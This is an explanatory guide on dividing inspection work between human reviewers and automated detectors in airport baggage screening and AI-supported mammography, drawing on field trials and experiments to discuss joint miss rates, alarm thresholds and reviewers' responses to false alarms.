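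3. **Test the instruction.** Give the machine the same items twice, once with the exact instruction it will have in use and once with a request to report everything of concern. Some items should contain a danger unrelated to the main target, and some should contain no danger at all. Read the answers in full and count the dangers that appear only in response to the open request. If there are many, widen the instruction or add a second check, and measure that check's false alerts on the items without a danger.

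4. **Count rare types separately.** A good overall score can hide a complete failure on ceramic knives or very small tumours. Vary the size, the position and the clutter around the target, and include items with more than one target. Use at least 30 confirmed examples of each type, bearing in mind that a machine that finds all 30 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Where 30 examples do not exist, record the miss rate for that type as unknown, even if the machine found the few that were available.

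## Dividing the work between reviewer and machine

An operator who knows which targets a machine misses must still decide whether the reviewer or the machine examines each item first, and which can overrule the other. In an invented example below, the same reviewer and machine together miss between 3% and 26% of targets, depending on how they share the work and how the reviewer responds to the machine.

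### Five ways to share the work

| Arrangement | What happens to each item | Error that no later step corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine filters first | The machine clears items that look harmless, and the reviewer sees only the rest. | A target that the machine clears |
| Machine marks while the person looks | The reviewer sees the image and the machine's marks together, then decides. | A correct mark that the reviewer dismisses |
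| Person reads first | The reviewer decides without help. If the machine finds a cleared item suspicious, someone looks again. | A correct alarm that the second look dismisses |
| Machine sends alarms to a physical search | Every alarm leads to a search. The reviewer inspects the items without an alarm. | A target without an alarm that the reviewer overlooks |
| Machine decides the easy cases | The machine clears or flags the items it is confident about and passes on the rest. | A target that the machine confidently clears |

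In all five, a target also gets through when the machine and the reviewer both overlook it.

Airports already use two of these arrangements. The software in newer X-ray machines draws a frame around anything that might be explosive. Under *on-screen alarm resolution*, the screener inspects the framed area and decides whether the alarm is right. Under *automated decision*, a bag with an alarm goes straight to an officer who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) puts the hit rate of current systems at 75–90% and their false alarm rate at 6–20%. Automated decision therefore sends 60 to 200 of every 1,000 harmless bags to the search table. Some countries keep the on-screen check because so many searches slow the checkpoint.

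Filtering is less advanced for cabin baggage. In 2022, the *News & Newsletter* of CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research, suggested that detection software could in future clear some bags without human inspection.

In a British breast-screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people first read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman for further tests but the AI flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the AI's suspicious regions shown on the screen.

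The arrangement also affects how often the reviewer sees a target. A filter that removes harmless items raises the prevalence of targets among the items left for the reviewer, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Sending alarms straight to a search lowers that prevalence.

### How often both checkers miss

Suppose an item is searched if either the reviewer or the machine flags it. A target then gets through only if both miss it. If the reviewer misses 30% of targets, the machine misses 10%, and their misses are independent, then 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of targets get through.

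Misses are seldom unrelated, because some targets are hard for everyone. To allow for this, give each checker a score of 1 for every target missed and 0 for every target found. The average score is the miss rate *m*, and its standard deviation is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Multiplying the two checkers' scores gives 1 only when both miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation φ times the two standard deviations. Hence

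P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With φ = 0.3, this gives 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.137, or about 7%, so a fairly modest correlation more than doubles the misses. In this example φ cannot exceed about 0.51, the value at which the reviewer misses everything the machine misses.

Relying too much on the machine can also raise the joint miss rate. If the machine misses 10% of targets, and a reviewer who misses 30% when working alone misses 80% of those the machine left unmarked, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%.

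An operator who sees only the final 7% or 8% cannot tell which of the two problems caused it, and they need different remedies. Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has decided keeps the reviewer from relying on it, but doesn't help with targets that are hard for both. Those targets need a different kind of check, such as a chemical test or a second camera angle.

Letting either checker flag an item also increases false alarms. Two checkers who each flag 10% of harmless items, independently of each other, together flag 19%. That is often the reason for giving the reviewer the final say, but the formula above no longer applies once a reviewer can dismiss an alarm. If the reviewer dismisses a share *r* of the machine's correct alarms and misses a share *q* of the targets it left unmarked, the miss rate becomes

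P(miss) = (1 − *m*₂)*r* + *m*₂*q*

With *r* = 20% and *q* = 80%, the combined miss rate is 18% + 8% = 26%, compared with 10% for the machine alone. Out of every 100 targets, the reviewer finds 2 that the machine missed and dismisses 18 that it had found. To miss fewer targets than the machine alone, this reviewer would have to dismiss less than about 2.2% of its correct alarms. A reviewer with the final say may still be worth having to remove false alarms, but an operator who expects the arrangement to reduce misses should measure *r* first.

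### Explosives alarms at the checkpoint

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared the two airport arrangements. In two experiments, screeners from two international airports searched for home-made bombs and bare explosives without software, with on-screen alarm resolution, or with automated decision. Automated decision gave the best detection by screener and software together, but slightly more false alarms. Hättenschwiler and colleagues judged the number of false alarms acceptable for an airport.

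Experienced screeners were already good at finding home-made bombs, which have wires and detonators to recognise, and the software improved their detection only of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job became substantially better at finding both. An airport that tests such software only on its best staff may therefore underestimate its value.

A later experiment shows how the on-screen check can fail. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, gave 98 professional screeners X-ray images in which bombs, guns and knives were inside laptops and other electrical devices. The simulated software marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images. When the devices lay in separate trays, the software helped screeners find more bombs. When the devices stayed inside the bags, screeners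 ignored many of the alarms and also missed most of the bombs that the software had not marked. In the formula, both *r* and *q* were high. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger recommend a further search of every bag with an explosives alarm.

That recommendation addresses only *r*. A screener who relies on the software will still miss bombs that it leaves unmarked, however the airport handles the alarms. The advantage of automated decision also depends on whether the officer who searches the bag recognises the bomb. The software in these experiments detected only explosives, so comparing the screener with the machine "alone" makes little sense at a checkpoint where somebody also has to find guns and knives.

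### Two people in a row

Safety organisations have long used a second person to check the first person's work. But people may make less effort when they know that somebody else is doing the same task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Cymek (2024) tested for this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using a task modelled on mammography. Participants searched blurred, noisy images for a letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. They searched by moving a small window that sharpened the area beneath it, which let Cymek record how much of each image they uncovered and how long they took.

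In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone. Another 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair and that neither would see the other's marks, a procedure called *blinded* inspection. Cymek found no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, though pairs also raised more false alarms (3.0 versus 1.6 over 320 images, still very few).

The first inspectors found about 50% of targets and the second about 46%. If their errors had been independent, the formula would give a joint detection rate of 73%. The actual rate was 71%, which corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.07. Letters scattered in random noise probably vary less in difficulty than tumours do, so an operator should not expect such a low correlation in real work.

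In the second experiment, which was nonblinded, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks, which were correct for the first three quarters of the images and absent from the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 seconds for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 34% of the unmarked targets and people working alone found 36%. Second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms than either other group.

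Seeing a partner's marks did not clearly make people perform worse than they would have alone, but each group had only about 20 members, enough to detect only a large effect. Cymek also reports that nonblinded pairs found 67% of targets in the last quarter. However, Cymek formed those pairs during the analysis, matching second inspectors with first inspectors whose real answers they had never seen, so we can't use the figure to determine whether blinded or nonblinded pairs are better.

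Earlier work gives more reason for concern. In a simulated chemical plant, where people had to do two other tasks simultaneously, Cymek and Manzey found that second inspectors checked substantially less when they could see a reliable partner's results. In another of Cymek's experiments, two people monitoring an automated plant at the same time cross-checked no more of its decisions in total than one person did alone. Workload may explain the difference, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Until someone separates these causes, a blinded second look seems the safer choice for reviewers who have other duties, such as answering a radio. Cymek suggests that a highly reliable machine might reduce people's effort in the same way, but these experiments did not include one.

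### Mammography in Sweden and Germany

Breast screening has the best field evidence on human and machine together, because later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that screening missed. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists as usual or with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, and the score determined only whether a second one did. The software also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers.

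*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three published analyses. Across 105,915 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. The radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. It counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening with AI was therefore no worse within the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance, but the trial did not establish that it was better on this measure. Sensitivity was 80.5%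 with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The sensitivity figures need careful interpretation because detection rose by 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis. Even so, two radiologists are a demanding comparison, and MASAI is good evidence that software can take over much of the second reader's work without more cancers being missed.

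Germany's PRAIM study used a different arrangement on a larger scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination and could choose whether to use the AI. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, 56.7% of the total, as "normal" before anyone read them. In what Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net, the AI showed nothing about the most suspicious 1.5% until the radiologist had given a verdict. If that verdict was "clear", the AI displayed a warning and marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

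Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their decision after 1,077 of them. Further tests then found 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as otherwise undetected, although the other radiologist might have caught a few. The radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 warnings, and we can learn only from later diagnoses how many of those also pointed to cancer.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with almost no difference in recalls. The comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the "normal" examinations with it and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were equally likely to end up in either group. Without the correction,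 the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without.

The "normal" tags offer rare evidence of how an all-clear affects readers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, readers found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one radiologist used the AI and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when neither did. The tag may therefore have led radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have found, but the counts are small, and the radiologists' habit of switching software could also have produced the gap.

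Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared all these "normal" examinations without a human reading. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower, with less than half of the reading left to do. Among the examinations left for radiologists, the rate of detected cancer would have risen from about 6 to about 16 per 1,000. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it counts a cancer as lost through filtering only if a radiologist had found it, and radiologists were looking at these examinations quickly. It leaves out cancers that both the software and the readers missed.

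Norwegian data suggest such shared misses are common. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newest version of one system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found but only 44.5% of interval cancers. If readers miss about a quarter of all cancers, as in MASAI's comparison group, and any score below the top counts as a machine miss, φ would be around 0.55.

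Much of that correlation reflects the limits of what an X-ray can show. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reported in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists who re-examined the mammograms of 119 interval cancers saw no abnormality in 69% of them. Some of those tumours may not have existed when the mammograms were taken. No division of work between readers and software can be expected to find a target that left no trace in the image.

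### When the machine is better than the reviewer

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM included a group in which the software made all the decisions. The studies show that people with AI can do at least as well as people without it, but not whether a person still improves the result when an operator has a very good machine.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended mostly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one example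 that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) takes from the meta-analysis, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates the meta-analysis, finds that people working with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 but fall short of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI by itself.

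The reasons seem to be partly psychological. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites the meta-analysis and a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues to show that people often worsen the decisions of a more accurate system. It suggests that people want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for. They also underestimate the system's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. A reviewer with these habits will dismiss too many correct alarms, and the earlier calculation shows that even a few are too many. Even an unbiased reviewer can fail, because improving on a machine that is right 95% of the time means recognising the other 5%, and the machine usually gives no sign of which cases those are.

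The average is a poor forecast for any one sensor review operation because results varied enormously between experiments. "The better of the two" is also a hard standard, since an operator may not know beforehand which is better, and picking the winner after the test favours whichever had the luckier sample. More importantly, a single performance score doesn't separate misses from false alarms, and an operation may need a reviewer who removes thousands of false alarms even if they add a few misses.

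In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) compared the two original human readers with the first reader paired with Google's AI. They used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and records of diagnoses over the following 39 months. In both arms, pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed *arbitration*, the British programme's procedure for disagreements and, at one of the centres, for all proposed recalls.

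Before arbitration, the person and the AI were much better than two people at catching cancers that screening had originally missed. At least one of them flagged 32% of the later interval cancers, compared with 15% for two people, and 34% of the cancers found at the next screening round, compared with 13%. Part of this advantage came from flagging more women overall, since specificity was 88.2% with the AI and 91.3% without it.

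Arbitration removed nearly all of the advantage. After it, the arm with AI caught 9% of interval cancers and 8% of next-round cancers, only about three percentage points more than the human arm in each case. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged for recall. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was for 84 of these women. In 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were not always unreasonable. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still decided against recall.

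Arbitration also raised specificity in the AI arm to 96.8%. By a rough calculation from the published rates, it spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but dismissed about 117 cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged, so it avoided about 33 false recalls for each cancer dismissed. Many of those cancers were found only years later, and it is unclear how many of them further tests would have found at the time. Few screening programmes could accept a recall rate of 12%, so arbitration was necessary, even though it discarded much of what the AI had added.

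Simulations can miss this effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms and estimated that replacing the second reader would raise detection by 17.7%. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, which used real arbitrators, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing the second reader still halved the number of first and second readings, although arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other.

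Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, is the closest thing to a field test of the machine alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist thus seems to have added about 6% to what the AI found, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set risk score went to a conference of radiologists, so even in the AI-alone results, people reviewed the AI's alarms before they affected patients.

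The case for a reviewer is strongest where a person can see the machine's errors. When the British researchers ran Google's system live at 12 sites, they had to reset its alarm threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones. A machine working alone would have applied the wrong threshold to every woman until somebody noticed. A reviewer can also find dangers outside the machine's task, as the screener does with knives. Neither argument requires a person to approve every alarm, and where a wrong alarm leads only to a quick bag search, the evidence favours letting the alarm stand.

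### Passing on only the hard cases

A reviewer who is no better than the machine overall may still be better at some kinds of items. *Selective deferral* is meant to exploit this by letting the machine decide the cases it handles well and pass the others to the reviewer.

Suppose a machine working alone would miss 10 of every 100 targets. Under selective deferral, it confidently clears 1 target, confidently flags 69 and passes 30 to a reviewer. Alone, it would have missed 9 of those 30, or 30%. If the reviewer misses only 20% of them, the total falls to 1 + 6 = 7. If the reviewer misses half, it rises to 1 + 15 = 16. The reviewer's average miss rate on ordinary items is a poor guide to which will happen, because the machine defers the difficult ones. An operator has to test the reviewer on the deferred items.

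Some evidence supports this approach. Eisemann and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis by Leibig and colleagues in which AI decided the clearly normal and clearly suspicious cases and radiologists decided the uncertain ones. This division did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions for baggage screening on data from one inspection site (*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*). They report that the hybrid method improved safety and saved labour, and they recommend a "Reject-priority" rule where safety requirements are strict and a "Clear-priority" rule where traffic is heavy.

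Deferral protects against errors only if the machine's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A model can be wrong on displays that people find trivial, as Wick found with tilted bars. If its confidence is high on those displays too, the item never reaches a reviewer, who would have seen the mistake at once. In-Mind's article describes a more ambitious version, in which the system also uses information about each user's strengths to request help. That requires detailed performance records for both the system and its users, by type of item, and few operations have such records for rare targets.

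An operator without them can start with a more cautious version, as MASAI did, and use the machine's score to decide how much human attention an item gets. If the machine is confident but wrong, one person still reads the item, though a second does not. Later, the operator can let the machine clear the types of item on which it has missed very few confirmed targets. If the audit didn't establish the miss rate for a type, a person should review those items regardless of the machine's confidence.

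## Setting the alarm threshold when targets are rare

Someone has to choose the alarm threshold, the score at which the machine raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more targets but also flags more harmless items. When targets are rare, nearly all alarms at a low threshold are false, and reviewers start to dismiss the true ones too. The review as a whole can therefore miss more targets with a low threshold than with a higher one.

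### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a machine inspects 100,000 items, 100 of which contain a target. It flags 90% of the targets and 10% of the harmless items, producing 90 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. The positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) is 90 ÷ 10,080, or 0.9%. If it flagged only 1% of the harmless items, there would be 999 false alarms and the positive predictive value would be 8.3%, so about eleven alarms in twelve would still be false.

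The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds that an alarm is correct = odds that an item contains a target × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Before any alarm, the odds of a target are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. With a hit rate of 90%, an alarm multiplies those odds by 9 if the false alarm rate is 10%, giving 1 to 111, and by 90 if the false alarm rate is 1%, giving about 1 to 11. For half the alarms to be correct, an alarm would have to multiply the odds by 999. This would require a false alarm rate of 0.09%, far below the 6–20% of airport explosives detectors.

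Prevalence matters as much as the quality of the machine. If one item in a hundred contained a target, the first machine's positive predictive value would rise from 0.9% to 8.3%. If half the items did, it would be 90%. A supplier who tests the machine on a set where half the items contain targets can truthfully advertise the 90% figure, even though 99 out of 100 alarms will be false in use.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the machine also misses more targets. Assuming the same equal-width bell curves as earlier, the first machine has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.56. The first three rows below keep that sensitivity and change only the threshold. The last row describes a better machine, with a *d′* of 3.61.

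| Setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine, low threshold | 90% | 10% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| First machine, stricter | 59% | 1% | 59 | 999 | 5.6% |
| First machine, very strict | 30% | 0.1% | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Better machine | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

Even when the threshold is raised so far that the first machine misses two thirds of the targets it used to find, most of its alarms are false. But its all-clears are almost always right. At the low threshold, only 10 of the 89,920 items without an alarm contain a target, or about one in 9,000.

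### How reviewers respond to alarms and silence

Researchers measure compliance as the share of items with alarms that the reviewer also flags, and reliance as the share of items without alarms that the reviewer clears. People who have experienced many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) studied how people respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Students had to decide whether to rework containers while doing sums as a second task. An alarm system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how common the faults were, which produced positive predictive values from 0.1 to 0.9.

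In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, students whose alarms had a positive predictive value of 0.1 acted on about 16% of them, while those whose alarms had a value of 0.7 or 0.9 acted on nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on practically all of them.

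Ignoring the alarms was a sensible choice for these students. They lost two points whether they missed a fault or reworked a good container, so they scored best by ignoring any alarm that was probably false, which also gave them more time for their sums. In real sensor review, a miss usually does far more harm than a needless search. But a reviewer who is unlikely to see a real target and loses time on every alarm may still act as if the two errors were equally bad.

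The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when Manzey and colleagues let a new group check each alarm against perfectly reliable data. A check took about eight seconds. Of the 32 students whose alarms had the two lowest predictive values, only two ignored more than half the alarms by the end. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little, but adding a third task brought the effect back at the lowest predictive value. However, when half or fewer of the alarms were correct, students who could check them completed about 19% fewer sums than those who couldn't.

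Reliance on the all-clears depended on how often they were right. In the first experiment, students accepted more than 90% of all-clears in every group except the one where most all-clears were wrong. When students could check, those whose all-clears were right 98% of the time hardly ever did, but those whose all-clears were right 93% of the time checked about 40% of them. With the third task, that 40% fell to about 9%. If a machine's all-clears are right 99.99% of the time, a reviewer who checks them will almost never find an error, and so will learn to stop checking.

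False alarms can also make people doubt the all-clears. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students search blurry pictures for the digit 3 and let them take a second look for a small penalty. Students whose aid raised many false alarms often looked again after both alarms and all-clears when the researchers described the task as cancer screening, but students with the same aid looked again much less when the task was described as sorting tissue. A little distrust might therefore help reviewers catch targets the machine misses, but a fifth of this aid's all-clears were wrong, so the students had better reason for distrust than most reviewers do.

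### When screeners dismiss half the true alarms

Unlike the students, professional screeners have an X-ray image to check each alarm against. In *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested whether that was enough by giving 122 airport screeners simulated explosives detectors. Huegli's article in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes the three versions of the detector.

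| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, which CASRA presents as evidence that compliance follows predictive value. But a perfect screener would produce the same match. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who accepts every true alarm and rejects every false one acts on exactly 30% of all alarms, so we can't tell from overall compliance whether screeners are dismissing the right ones.

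With the typical detector, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which often look like a harmless organic lump. They still acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. They also found 79–88% of complete bombs whichever detector they had, far more than the two weaker detectors marked.

Huegli and colleagues call the result a strong cry-wolf effect. Distrust may be only part of the cause, because even a screener who had never seen a false alarm might fail to recognise a marked lump as dangerous and let the bag through. The students could always get the right answer by checking, but screeners often can't identify a bare explosive from its X-ray image. A remedy that restores a screener's trust in the detector does not make the lump any easier to recognise.

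The experiment's predictive values imply that about 9% of its images contained explosives. CASRA puts the figure at only 1–2% at real checkpoints, even counting the fictional threats and covert tests that airports add. At that rate, the typical detector's positive predictive value would be between 4% and 8% instead of 30%, so screeners would have even less reason to act on an alarm.

If reviewers in the invented example see only the items that trigger an alarm and dismiss half of the true alarms, they find 45 of the 100 targets. The machine's hit rate is 90%, but the combined system's is only 45%. The supplier's test report would not show this loss, because the loss occurs after the machine raises the alarm.

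In the later experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners looked for bombs hidden in electrical devices, using a detector that raised fewer false alarms. They still ignored 42% of the true alarms when the devices lay in trays and 54% when the devices stayed in bags. When the detector raised no alarm for a bomb, screeners missed it 60% of the time in trays and 82% of the time in bags. These figures imply that screeners using the detector found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, although the detector alone had marked 75%.

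Huegli and colleagues say screeners missed bombs when there was no alarm because they relied too much on the detector. That is plausible, but those bombs may have been very hard to see, and no group searched the packed bags without the software for comparison. Screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust in the detector had no clear relation to their compliance or reliance, so an operator who wants to know whether reviewers dismiss true alarms has to count the dismissals.

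### Stricter thresholds and graded alarms

A stricter threshold can reduce misses if it makes people more likely to act on the alarms that remain. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared two alarm systems in the same simulated plant, where students again had no way to check the alarms. The system with the low threshold had a positive predictive value of 0.43, and the stricter one had a value of 0.69. The stricter system missed more faulty containers by itself, but the students acted on its alarms so consistently that they and the system together missed fewer.

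The same reversal is possible in the invented example. At the low threshold, reviewers who dismiss half of the true alarms find 45 targets. At the stricter threshold, the machine marks only 59 targets, but reviewers find more than 45 if they act on at least 77% of the true alarms, which is doubtful. Faults were common in the students' task (30% of containers), so a moderate change in the threshold made most alarms correct. In the invented example, only one item in a thousand is a target, so the positive predictive value rises only from 0.9% to 5.6%, and reviewers may not notice the difference.

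People may underuse an aid even when its predictive values are high. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave students an aid that was right in 90% of its alarms and 90% of its all-clears, which made it better at the task than they were. The students still followed it less than they should have. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the aid and improved their results.

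*Graded alarms* keep the low threshold but separate strong evidence from weak, for instance with a red alarm and a yellow warning. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested this with 44 students. Every version flagged 68 of 100 containers, about 29 of which were faulty.

| Version | Signals (share correct) | Signals the students acted on |
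|---|---|---|
| One kind of alarm | 68 red (43%) | 38 |
| Alarm and warning | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Alarm and two warnings | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

Students with graded alarms reworked fewer good containers but did not miss significantly fewer faulty ones, perhaps because they seldom acted on yellow warnings. With one kind of warning, about 14 of the faulty containers had a red alarm and 15 had a yellow warning. The students acted on every red alarm but on fewer than a quarter of the yellow warnings, so they let through most of the faulty containers marked yellow. With two kinds of warning, they treated yellow almost as an all-clear, much as if someone had raised the alarm threshold.

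In Zirk and colleagues' comparison, the strict single alarm also led to fewer misses than either graded version. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on people's use of automated aids, reports similar performance with yes-or-no cues and graded judgements. The evidence for grading is therefore mainly that it saves needless work. Grading would suit an operation that assigns a different action to each grade, such as a full search for red and a quick chemical test for yellow. Reviewers will probably ignore yellow if it means only "use your judgement".

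### A second machine or a fixed rule

Another way to remove false alarms is to send alarmed items to a second machine before a person sees them. Suppose this machine also has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and its errors are independent of the first machine's. It keeps 81 of the 90 true alarms and 999 of the 9,990 false ones. The stricter threshold produced the same number of false alarms but only 59 true ones, so adding the second machine finds 22 more targets.

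The two machines' errors may not be independent, and the same is true when a person and a machine check the same item. If the second machine repeated half of the first machine's false alarms, nearly 5,000 would remain and the positive predictive value would be only 1.6%. A different kind of sensor is therefore the better choice for the second machine. It also discards nine true alarms in this example, so an operator has to test the pair on confirmed targets rather than rely on the two suppliers' figures.

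Regulations may limit the choice. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on XP-DITE, a European project on checkpoint design, explains that EU rules at the time did not let airports use detectors that met the minimum standard only in combination, or adopt alternative procedures for resolving alarms.

A *fixed rule* removes the reviewer's discretion instead of trying to improve it. Airline pilots, for example, must obey collision warnings without first judging whether they are right. Manzey and colleagues recommend such binding orders where people cannot check alarms and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. For cabin baggage, CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every alarmed bag for a further search whenever the positive predictive value is below 0.5, as it nearly always is when targets are rare. Sending the bags automatically, as under automated decision, has the same effect.

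Requiring screeners to search every bag that triggers an alarm can lead them to more explosives than a detector with a higher hit rate would. If screeners dismiss half the true alarms from the detector with an 86% hit rate, its alarms lead them to 43% of bare explosives. If they must search every alarmed bag, the detector with a 60% hit rate leads them to 60%, provided that the search finds what is there. They would then also search 5% of harmless bags. CASRA cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could handle that many without more staff, but it considers searching 20% of bags impractical.

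Screeners must still inspect images that don't trigger an alarm. The bag search also needs attention, because the officers doing it now face rare targets too. In the invented example, they would open more than 10,000 items to find 90 targets. A chemical test with a clear result is safer here than a quick look inside the bag.

### How many searches a target is worth

The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless search. If *p* is the probability that an item contains a target, *M* the cost of missing it and *S* the cost of a search, including the delay, then searching is worthwhile when

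*p* × *M* > *S*, or *p* > *S* ÷ *M*

If missing a target is as bad as 200 needless searches, any item with more than a 0.5% chance of containing one is worth searching. Whether a threshold is too low therefore depends on the chance that an item just above it contains a target, which is lower than the average across all alarms. In the invented example, moving from the very strict setting to the stricter one finds 29 more targets and adds 899 false alarms, or about 31 for each extra target. Moving from there to the low threshold finds another 31 targets and adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 290 for each.

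If finding a target is worth 200 searches, the operator should therefore choose the middle setting. The low threshold's overall average of 111 false alarms per target is misleading because it makes that setting look worthwhile. An operator looking for bombs would put the value of a target much higher and choose the low threshold. These figures assume that every alarm leads to a search. If reviewers can dismiss alarms, the operator should count the targets that reviewers actually find at each setting.

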